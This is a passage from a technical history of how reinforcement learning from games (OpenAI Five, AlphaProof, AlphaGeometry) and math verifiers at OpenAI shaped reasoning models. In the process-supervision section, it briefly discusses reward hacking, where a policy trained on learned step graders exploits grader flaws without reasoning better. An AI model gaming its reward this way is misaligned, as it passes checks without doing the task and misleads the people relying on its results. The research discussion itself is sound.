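Two games were too few to show whether OpenAI Five had weaknesses that people could learn to exploit, and players had found many in the one-on-one bot. OpenAI therefore let the public play OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it. Excluding the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, it won 99.0%. However, every match used a restricted form of Dota with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules still decided which items to buy.

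The computing power is easiest to judge beside the language models of the following years:

| System | Parameters | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, at the OG match | 159 million | 770 |
| Rerun | 159 million | 150 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3,640 |
| InstructGPT, starting from GPT-3 | 175 billion | 60 |

OpenAI Five used about 13 times as much compute as InstructGPT, though its network was about a thousandth of the size. The ratio is rough, and Berner and colleagues warned that the total for OpenAI Five is hard to define because of "surgery", their method of continuing training after changing the network or the game. Their figure also covers only the machines that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Playing the games accounted for most of the rest.

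OpenAI had run reinforcement learning on a much larger scale almost three years before InstructGPT, so its alignment team could have known how to use more of it. InstructGPT's run was probably smaller partly because its reward model was reliable only for text similar to what its contractors had ranked, whereas Dota supplied as many scored games as the machines could play.

Some people also contributed to both Dota and InstructGPT. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five lists Christiano and Schulman as contributors. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues thanked Brockman and three other Dota veterans, Brooke Chan, Chris Hesse and Michael Petrov, for work on the infrastructure behind the project.

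### The robot hand

OpenAI's robotics team also used Rapid to train a network to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a single five-fingered robot hand (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). The network trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. An existing program worked out which turns would solve the puzzle, so the network only had to learn how to make them.

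Because no simulation matches a real hand and cube exactly, the team randomly varied properties of the simulated world and automatically widened the variation as the network improved. The best version succeeded in 60% of trials on a cube that needed 15 turns and 20% on one that needed 26, the most any cube can require. These percentages come from only ten trials, and the cube contained sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system estimated the angles from camera images instead, it never completed the 26-turn sequence.

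OpenAI's credits for o1 list two members of this team, Jerry Tworek as the project's overall leader and Ilge Akkaya as a foundational contributor. Both had worked on large-scale reinforcement learning years before o1, although in robotics and without self-play.

### Scaling a simple method until it breaks

According to OpenAI's 2018 post, RL researchers, including its own, generally expected long games to need something new, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals for another. The Dota team kept PPO, an existing algorithm, and made it take account of rewards further in the future. By the middle of 2018, a reward lost half its weight for every five minutes of delay. The longest such half-life in the PPO paper was half a second.

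Altman recalled years later that Pachocki and Sidor scaled up RL "to see where it broke", and evidence from the time supports this. The contribution statement in the Dota paper credits the two with the first version of Rapid, which they built to demonstrate the benefits of large-scale computing in RL. Sidor had also complained in the Y Combinator interview that researchers kept adding features to their models to solve invented problems, while very few tried to understand existing methods and their limits. He gave the example of a common belief that training on several machines required small batches of data, which lasted until a team at Facebook fixed the bugs in its image classification code and found that much larger batches worked.

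The other half of the belief was that most of the work is engineering. When Altman asked during the interview how much of the Dota project had been machine learning science, Sidor said almost none of the daily work was, and put the total at "a few person weeks". He added that good scientific judgment still mattered, but mostly in deciding what not to try. The team valued people who wrote correct code above those who could build exotic models, because a bug in a learning system usually makes the results slightly worse instead of causing a crash, and it could take a day of training to notice. For example, OpenAI Five was already beating good amateurs when the team found that its code gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

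This way of working also changed how the team planned. Brockman recalled that the team had first set targets such as beating a certain player by a set date. When it missed one, nobody knew what to do differently, because all they could do was come up with more ideas. The team switched to listing what it would try by the following week, and a score on the wall showed whether the best bot was improving.

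The Dota results support the belief in scale, but with more qualifications than OpenAI's announcements imply. In early training, a batch eight times larger made learning only about 2.5 times faster. Rerun became much stronger than OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute, because the team already knew which settings worked and did not have to change them during training. The team also tried training with up to 25 heroes. That system reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players, but it improved too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. The project showed quite convincingly that a familiar algorithm could achieve much more than specialists expected, provided that skilled engineers kept improving the rest of the system.

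Training also required an enormous amount of experience. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any contest between two teams that computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel, but writing an essay or proving a theorem is not such a contest.

### From Dota to GPT-4 and chief scientist

Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017 with a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) credits him with leading the development of OpenAI Five and GPT-4 as director of research, and with helping refocus the company on scaling. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Analytics India Magazine reported that Altman had singled him out for leading its pretraining. In a later tribute, Altman gave Sidor equal credit.

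The two therefore rose partly through work other than reinforcement learning, but they approached it much as they had approached Dota. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a core part of the project was building infrastructure and optimization methods that behaved predictably at very different scales. Pachocki compared the work to building a spaceship, where every component has to be right and nothing may break, and said the basic formula had hardly changed in years.

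Other veterans moved to language models. David Farhi studied theoretical particle physics before he joined the Dota team in 2018. He led it in 2019 and then worked on Minecraft and large language models, according to the Computer History Museum's *David Farhi*. Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI co-founder, had led the robotics team and helped build the robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube. By the time he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Wojciech Zaremba*, he headed the language and code generation teams, whose work included GPT-3, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

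Before working on the Dota 2 bots, Brockman and Jie Tang co-wrote the 2016 paper on OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for RL experiments, with Schulman, Zaremba and others. Tang then helped develop both the one-on-one bot and OpenAI Five. Brockman had come from startup engineering and never finished college. He told Y Combinator that he had made only one machine learning contribution to the one-on-one bot, a month's work on imitating human players. The rest of his work on the project was infrastructure, and the InstructGPT team also thanked him for infrastructure work.

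Unlike Silver and Brown, few of these people had trained as games researchers. They were a theorist, a physicist and several engineers who learned large-scale reinforcement learning on the job. They count as game-playing researchers because of what they built at OpenAI, and they all had experience running very large experiments.

On May 14, 2024, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. Fortune (2024) noted that Sutskever had taken part in the brief removal of Altman as chief executive six months earlier. The appointment put a leader of the Dota project in charge of OpenAI's research, though Sutskever had himself helped develop the one-on-one bot and had written a 2017 paper on self-play with Pachocki, Sidor and two others. By then, Pachocki had also spent years on language models. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow had convinced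 him and Sidor that they could scale up the training of reasoning models.

### Pachocki's account of the belief in scale

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published by OpenAI, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company came to believe in scale around 2017, after several projects had kept improving with more computing power. He says it then sought far more compute than it had planned for and concentrated its research on a few directions that could use it. In a footnote, he names the projects as self-play, robotics and, "in retrospect most notably", recurrent networks trained to model language, which led to the GPT models.

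This is a striking choice for someone who had led the Dota project. He said "in retrospect," and GPT's later success could have changed how he remembers the importance of language in 2017. But Brockman was already using language as his example that year. At the start of the Y Combinator interview, before Dota came up, he described a network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, which a slightly smaller network could not do. He said nobody knew what a larger one would learn, because the hardware to run it did not exist yet.

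## Theorem proving and school mathematics at OpenAI, 2020–2023

A computer can check a numerical answer or a proof written in a formal language, just as it can check the result of a game of Go or Dota 2. Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI researchers used both kinds of mathematical check to make language models better at reasoning.

### GPT-f and the comparison with Go

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), Polu and Sutskever introduced GPT-f, a language model that proves theorems in the formal system Metamath. They compared theorem proving to learning Go, which they described as a miniature formal system. In both cases, a program can check whether it has succeeded and generate new data to learn from.

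GPT-f works backwards from the statement it has to prove. Each step applies an axiom or an earlier theorem, whose hypotheses become new goals. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it can use the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but nothing in the goal determines B. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1 for B, which leaves two easier goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. Conventional provers are bad at inventing such terms, and Polu and Sutskever hoped that a language model would be better at it.

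For each goal, GPT-f proposed 32 steps, and a checking program rejected the invalid ones. The search then moved to the goal reached by the most probable series of steps. Later versions chose goals with a value function, much as AlphaGo used a network to judge positions. The team ran searches on known theorems, recorded which goals GPT-f had proved, and trained the model to predict from a goal alone whether GPT-f would prove it. If a step left two goals with estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of being proved, its value was 0.45, because the proof needed both. The proofs GPT-f found were also added to its training data.

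Two rounds of learning from its own searches raised the success rate of a 774-million-parameter GPT-f model from 42.6% to 47.2%. Language-model pretraining made a bigger difference, although the team tried only those two rounds. The same model reached 31.6% without pretraining, 39.6% after pretraining on web text, and 42.6% after further pretraining on mathematics and code. With more attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.2% of a held-out set, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. The Metamath community accepted 23 of its proofs into the library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

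Polu and Sutskever wrote that Szymon Sidor, Jakub Pachocki and three others had inspired many of the ideas in their paper and given guidance throughout. So Sidor and Pachocki, the two leaders of the Dota project, were involved in getting language models to reason by September 2020, four years before o1.

### Proofs that became training data

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues switched to Lean, a formal language in which proofs are typically a tenth as long as in Metamath. They also explained why AlphaZero's methods would not carry over directly to theorem proving. A Go player chooses from a limited list of moves, whereas a proof step can contain any mathematical expression. A prover also has no opponent that improves along with it, so it can get stuck on theorems that are too hard.

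Polu and colleagues argued that the main benefit of self-play is a supply of gradually harder problems, and that a large collection of statements of varied difficulty could replace self-play, even without proofs of those statements. In each round, the model tries to prove all the statements, Lean checks the attempts, and the successful proofs become training data for the next version. The team called this expert iteration and traced it to AlphaZero. By the ninth round, the model had proved 76.0% of some 25,000 library theorems, up from 67.8%, and had generated over 90% of its own training data.

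More attempts alone might have achieved the same thing, so the team compared expert iteration with repeated attempts without retraining on computer-generated inequalities. The hardest level had 800 inequalities, and the model had seen no proofs of that difficulty. Expert iteration proved six of them, while repeated attempts proved none. Six is a small number, but it shows the model learning to do something that extra search had not achieved.

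The gains on competition problems were modest. The team wrote 327 practice problems in Lean by hand, and the final model solved 36.6% of the test problems within 64 attempts each, up from 33.6% before the nine rounds. Across the test and validation sets, the problems it solved included two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one in a much weaker form than the original. Polu and colleagues wrote that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

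Safety researchers and others on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether to welcome this work. In the comments under *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one person asked OpenAI to stop, while another thought the work was some of the best capabilities research from an alignment perspective. Another hope was that such a system would produce mathematics useful for alignment before it became general.

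Other companies soon overtook OpenAI in formal proof. In November 2022 Meta AI (2022) announced a prover that had solved ten IMO problems, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof later went much further. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025 wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no tools, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. That approach is closer to OpenAI's other line of mathematical work, which began with school word problems.

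### School problems and trained verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems, with their paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Language models did badly, partly because they had no way to recover from a mistake mid-solution. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 20.6% after training on the problems, but only 5.2% when it had to answer without writing out steps. Cobbe and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the full GPT-3.

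Cobbe and colleagues had the model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict the mark from the text of the solution. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system gave the answer that the verifier rated highest. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. The researchers estimated that the method helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, though every answer now required 100 attempts.

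The verifier predicted after every token whether the solution would be correct, which eventually worked better than judging only complete solutions. Cobbe and colleagues described it as a value function, since it evaluated partial solutions roughly as AlphaGo's value network evaluated unfinished games.

The estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters soon looked far too pessimistic. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that reached 81.5% with a separate verifier. The model was trained on problems and solutions generated by GPT-3.5, so some of its ability came from a much stronger model.

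### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, then the chance of success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 20% of the time fails ten times in a row with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. At least one of ten attempts therefore succeeds about 89% of the time, without any improvement in the model.

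The 20% has to be the chance of solving that particular problem. If a model always solves a fifth of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't help. Most real cases are in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of its mathematics problems and found that, for many of them, correct solutions appeared but were rare. At a 1% chance per attempt, ten attempts include a correct solution about 10% of the time, and 100 attempts about 63%.

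An imperfect checker lowers these figures. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer it accepts. Each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a correct answer and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Only 71% of accepted answers (20 out of 28) will be correct, however many attempts the system makes.

| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success if one in ten wrong answers passes |
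|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 71% |

The limit is lower for a weaker model. With a 5% chance per attempt and the same checker, success never exceeds 34%. With a perfect checker, the weaker model would eventually catch up. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem on two sets of programming tasks whose tests did not cover every case. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. When the researchers accounted for the harm from wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

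Choosing the answer that a trained verifier rates highest can become less accurate as the pool of answers grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier rates highly. In the GSM8K experiments, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that such wrong answers caused the drop.

Formal proof comes closest to the perfect checker in the formula. *Large Language Monkeys* notes that software tests are less thorough than proof checkers. But even Lean can only check a proof against the formal statement, so it would also accept a valid proof of a weakened version of an olympiad problem.

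### Grading every step

Checking the final answer also rewards solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues therefore compared two ways to train a verifier: outcome supervision, which labels the whole solution based on its answer, and process supervision, which labels each step.

The step labels had to come from people, who marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but did not advance the solution, and negative otherwise. For most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The final training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but that its current verifier rated highly, since the verifier must have scored at least one step wrongly. Tests on smaller models suggested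 that this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

The process-supervised verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution, so one doubtful step can give an otherwise convincing solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.25.

The team tested the verifiers on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. A version of GPT-4 before preference tuning wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the process-supervised verifier chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It did better than the outcome-supervised verifier, which was only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The advantage of process supervision grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, process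 supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

These two verifiers had learned from different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. In a follow-up with smaller models, the team trained both methods on identical solutions, labeled by its best verifier instead of by people. Process supervision still did better with every amount of data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) had found little difference between the methods on school math problems, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to its much smaller number of step labels.

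Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision was safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding only outcomes leaves more room for reward hacking. Unlike the InstructGPT team, they reported a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also produced better results. They hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt it. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presented the alignment benefit alongside the record score.

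The experiments support the claim about performance better than the claim about safety. The team deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning, so it never tested how a model behaves when step scores are its reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on such scores can exploit flaws in the grader without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly says that learned step graders bring back the weakness that verifiable rewards had removed for final answers. Human step labels are also hard to collect at scale, and they may not always be necessary. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a whole solution succeeds, and finds that the model also gets better at judging individual steps.

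### Who worked on mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* had ten authors, including John Schulman, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment. Several others had worked on reinforcement learning (RL) in games. Karl Cobbe had designed video games for testing RL systems, Yura Burda and Harri Edwards had studied curiosity as a way to explore Atari games, and Bowen Baker had trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Hunter Lightman, the first author, had instead built data infrastructure for self-driving cars at Nuro, according to OpenAI's biography for a July 2023 talk.

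This is strong evidence against a clear division between alignment researchers and game researchers. About 16 months before o1, Leike, the head of alignment, and several specialists in RL for games co-authored a paper that presented a method and argued for its safety. However, the author list does not show who contributed which idea, and Leike was not one of the four primary authors.

The GSM8K paper had a similar mix of authors, but without Leike. They included Schulman, Christopher Hesse from the Dota team, Jerry Tworek from the robotics team, and Lukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the Transformer paper. Game researchers and language researchers were working together on mathematical reasoning by 2021.

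Daniel Selsam had a background in formal reasoning. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, a neural network for SAT, the basic logic problem of determining whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a set of conditions. A proposed solution is quick to check but can be very hard to find. NeuroSAT was trained only on whether each problem had a solution, but it also learned to find solutions. It could solve larger problems than any it had trained on by running for longer, an early example of the benefits of test-time compute. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was a co-author.

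NeuroSAT could not compete with conventional SAT solvers. A follow-up paper, *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019), used a modified version to periodically guide a conventional solver's choice of what to try next, and the solver completed 10% more problems within the time limit. Stanislas Polu recalled in Latent Space's *Agents @ Work* having also experimented with AI for SAT before joining OpenAI in 2019. At OpenAI, Selsam helped prepare the mathematical text used in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and later led the Agents team, whose work became part of o1.

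Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on the MathGen team, which taught models to solve high school competition problems. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes the team as instrumental in developing reasoning models. By November 2023, according to a Reuters story carried by RNZ (2023), OpenAI had merged MathGen with the Code Gen team to form an "AI scientist" group, which was trying to improve the reasoning of existing models.

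Lightman told Sequoia Capital that colleagues had built several "bespoke systems" for mathematics over the years, and that a model trained with the o1 method then outscored all of them. o1 was not simply a later version of MathGen's systems.

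## Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, 2022–2024

In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, Google DeepMind's specialized mathematics systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored as many points as a silver medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm, and some of its developers had worked on AlphaZero. Language-model researchers built AlphaGeometry 2 and trained it without reinforcement learning.

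### How AlphaGeometry adds points to a diagram

Geometry proofs often need a point or line that the problem does not mention. For example, one can prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C by adding D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides, so their angles match too.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules to derive everything that follows from the known facts. If it does not reach the goal, the language model proposes another point and the engine tries again. The system keeps up to 512 candidate diagrams at a time and can add points in up to 16 rounds.

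The engine also does algebra. It writes facts about angles as linear equations and solves them together. For example, $a-b=b-c$ and $d-c=a-d$ give $b=d$. It treats ratios of lengths the same way by taking logarithms.

Very few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so the team generated its own. It sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and had the engine deduce what it could from each. For every fact the engine found, software worked backwards to the points and steps its proof required. If the proof used a point that the fact itself did not depend on, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million needed added points. The team trained a small language model with 151 million parameters on all of them, and then again on the 9 million.

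Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems. Its engine solved 14 by itself and 25 with the language model's help, while the average gold medalist would have solved about 26. The engine solved 18 with human-written rules for adding points and 15 with suggestions from GPT-4.

Later work casts doubt on how much AlphaGeometry needed its trained model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random also solved 25 of the 30 problems, and that a better set of hand-written rules solved 28. Differences in the engine or the number of attempts may explain part of the gap from the earlier 18, but a system could evidently match AlphaGeometry's score without learning where to add points.

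### The second version

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes improvements to almost every part of the system. Its formal language can now express moving points and linear equations between lengths or angles, which raised the share of the olympiad's 2000–2024 geometry problems it could state from 66% to 88%. On a set of 25 problems, the new engine finished in 3.4 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for the old one.

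The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, half of which required adding points to the diagram, and the new language model was built on Google's Gemini. The system also ran several kinds of search at once. When an attempt failed, the system saved any facts it had proved about the original problem in a database shared by the searches.

| System | 30 problems from the first test | All 50 problems, 2000–2024 |
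|---|---|---|
| First engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Second engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |
| Average gold medalist | 25.9 | 40.9 |

Generating varied suggestions was essential. When the language models gave only their most probable suggestion, without a wider search, they solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed added points. With 32 random samples, they solved 9. Of the eight problems that the full system missed, six involved concepts, such as inequalities, that its language could not express.

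Like AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry combines a neural network with search. But its language model learned only by imitating proofs that the engine had generated, not from the results of its own attempts. Chervonyi and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as something that might help with the remaining problems.

### AlphaProof turned theorem proving into a game

AlphaProof is much closer to the Go programs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published its full method in Nature 16 months after the olympiad, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They treated proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. The position consists of the known facts and the goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short command that changes them. In a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for instance, one tactic takes "P and Q" as an assumption and another uses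 it to simplify the goal. The game ends when Lean accepts the proof or the computing budget runs out. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, takes the current state of a proof, proposes possible tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which started from random values, it was first trained to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate some 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library.

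The network guides a tree search that uses almost the same formula as AlphaGo Zero's. The main change is the value of a move. In Go this is the expected result of the game, whereas AlphaProof uses the estimated number of steps left, $T$:

$$Q = 0.99^{T-1}.$$

A tactic has a value of 1 if it leaves one step to go, 0.90 if it leaves 11, and 0.50 if it leaves 70.

Other changes deal with features of proofs that Go lacks. AlphaProof cannot list every possible tactic, so the network generates six at a time, according to the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement. The search discards tactics that Lean rejects, and the network generates more at positions the search visits often.

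A tactic can also split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. AlphaProof then counts only the steps in the part with the longest proof. For example, a split into parts that need ten and three steps counts as ten, while a split into parts that need seven and six counts as seven. AlphaProof's search therefore favors the second, more even split, although both take 13 steps in total. The search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because the whole proof fails if that part does.

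AlphaProof has no opponent, so unlike a Go program, which must commit to a move and wait for a reply, it can keep expanding a single search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

### Eighty million practice problems

Theorem proving has no single starting position like Go's empty board, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to train on, far more than people had written in Lean.

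The team therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language. Experts wrote the first translations, about 2,500 of them. The model then produced more, and a fast version of AlphaProof checked whether they were equivalent to known correct ones. The team added the successful examples to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. By the time of the olympiad, the system correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems on its first try.

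AlphaProof's formalization system translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Accurate translation mattered less than it would in an exam, because even a bad translation is a precise mathematical statement that AlphaProof could practice proving or disproving.

During training, a coordinating program repeatedly chose a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof either to prove or to disprove it. The program gave the most weight to new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved in only some of its recent attempts. It weighted these ten times as heavily as statements that AlphaProof kept failing to solve, and 1,000 times as heavily as those it had mastered. AlphaProof also searched longer on statements it had failed to solve before. The coordinator thus supplied problems of suitable difficulty, which Polu and colleagues at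 OpenAI had identified in 2022 as the main benefit of self-play.

After each successful search, AlphaProof trained its network to choose the tactics in the finished proof and to predict how many steps remained. The network learned nothing from failed searches, whereas AlphaGo Zero had also learned from lost games. In this respect AlphaProof was closer to OpenAI's expert iteration, though it had a much stronger search and several thousand times as many problems. Hubert and colleagues accurately call their method "AlphaZero-inspired", but it also draws on earlier work with language models.

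This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips), and producing the translations took another 100,000. By the end, AlphaProof could solve roughly 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not match that even with far more search.

### Training again for a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning after it received the question. Gemini wrote variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results, then built on the most promising ones until there were hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on these variants and the original problem, using the same loop as before. Each success on an easier variant updated the network and could help it solve the original.

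Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry and on 189 from the Putnam, a competition for American undergraduates:

| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
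| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These results support the argument for test-time compute but also show how much may be needed. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours multiplied the computing by 360 and added about 11 percentage points in each competition. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's entire main training phase. The table does not show how much of the later improvement came from the variants, because even the smaller variant run used 100 times as much computing as the 12-hour search.

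Results also varied widely by subject. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 73% of those in algebra, but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements. On an easier set of competition problems, it solved 96% using two TPU-minutes per problem. OpenAI's 2022 prover had solved 36.6%, although DeepMind first corrected some faulty problems in the set before testing AlphaProof on it.

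### The 2024 olympiad

The olympiad gives contestants six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training before the problems came out, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked its solutions under the official rules.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported full marks on four problems, for a score of 28 out of 42. That was one point below the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

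The comparison with a silver medalist holds only for the score. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three solutions, on a large amount of hardware. Experts also translated the problems into formal language by hand. The hand translation may have made little difference to the result, because in a side experiment the automatic translator correctly translated the same three problems that AlphaProof solved.

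Some problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones with searches of up to ten minutes. It disproved 99% of them on the first problem and 98% on the second, but only 7% on the sixth and hardest. Hubert and colleagues thus used AlphaProof to check a general language model that guessed well but could not identify its correct guesses.

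Gowers called one of AlphaProof's constructions very impressive and well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. A later blog post, *alphaproof and the imo*, reviewed the solutions less favorably. On the second problem, AlphaProof had found the key idea of looking at remainders after division by $ab+1$, but a small OpenAI reasoning model, o4-mini-high, could also solve the problem informally when given that idea as a hint. On the sixth, AlphaProof had worked through a very long series of cases without proving the general properties that people use. The proof is correct but does little to help a reader understand why the statement is true. The post suggested that training only on whether a proof succeeds does not reward a system for finding a more illuminating one.

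One of the unsolved problems was about a snail trying to cross a grid of hidden monsters. Understanding it takes almost no mathematical knowledge, yet DeepMind's experts needed more than a day to state it in Lean. People naturally think about a strategy for the snail, but Lean's library had no convenient way to describe one. Even a perfect proof checker is only useful for problems that someone can first express in its language. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematicians also have to invent new ones. They also say that training such a system is probably beyond the means of most academic groups.

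### The teams behind the two systems

Google DeepMind named Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran as AlphaProof's leaders and David Silver and Pushmeet Kohli as its advisers. Silver and Hubert were the first and second authors of the AlphaZero paper. Julian Schrittwieser, a main contributor to AlphaProof, had helped develop AlphaGo Zero and led the MuZero paper. Another contributor, Tom Zahavy, had used AlphaZero to study creativity in chess.

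Hubert also led a 2021 paper on planning when there are too many possible actions to consider them all, and AlphaProof uses that approach to sample tactics. He helped develop the technique for games and then applied it to theorem proving, which is much stronger evidence that the method came from games research than the use of PPO is for language models.

Thang Luong led the work on AlphaGeometry 2 and on a separate system that reasoned in natural language. Under him, Trieu Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi led the development of AlphaGeometry 2, and Golnaz Ghiasi, Garrett Bingham and YaGuang Li led the development of the natural-language system. Quoc Le advised both projects. Luong and Le were language researchers who had worked on neural machine translation years earlier.

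The two groups also cooperated. Silver and Le managed the overall olympiad project with Kohli and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Edward Lockhart contributed to both AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof was DeepMind's clearest successor to AlphaZero, but by 2024 it already depended on a general language model, Gemini, for its practice problems, its candidate answers and the variants it trained on.

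The natural-language system, built on Gemini, did not need anyone to translate the problems into a formal language. Google DeepMind also tried it on the 2024 olympiad and said the results "showed great promise", but published no score. The company's gold-medal entry a year later worked in natural language from start to finish.

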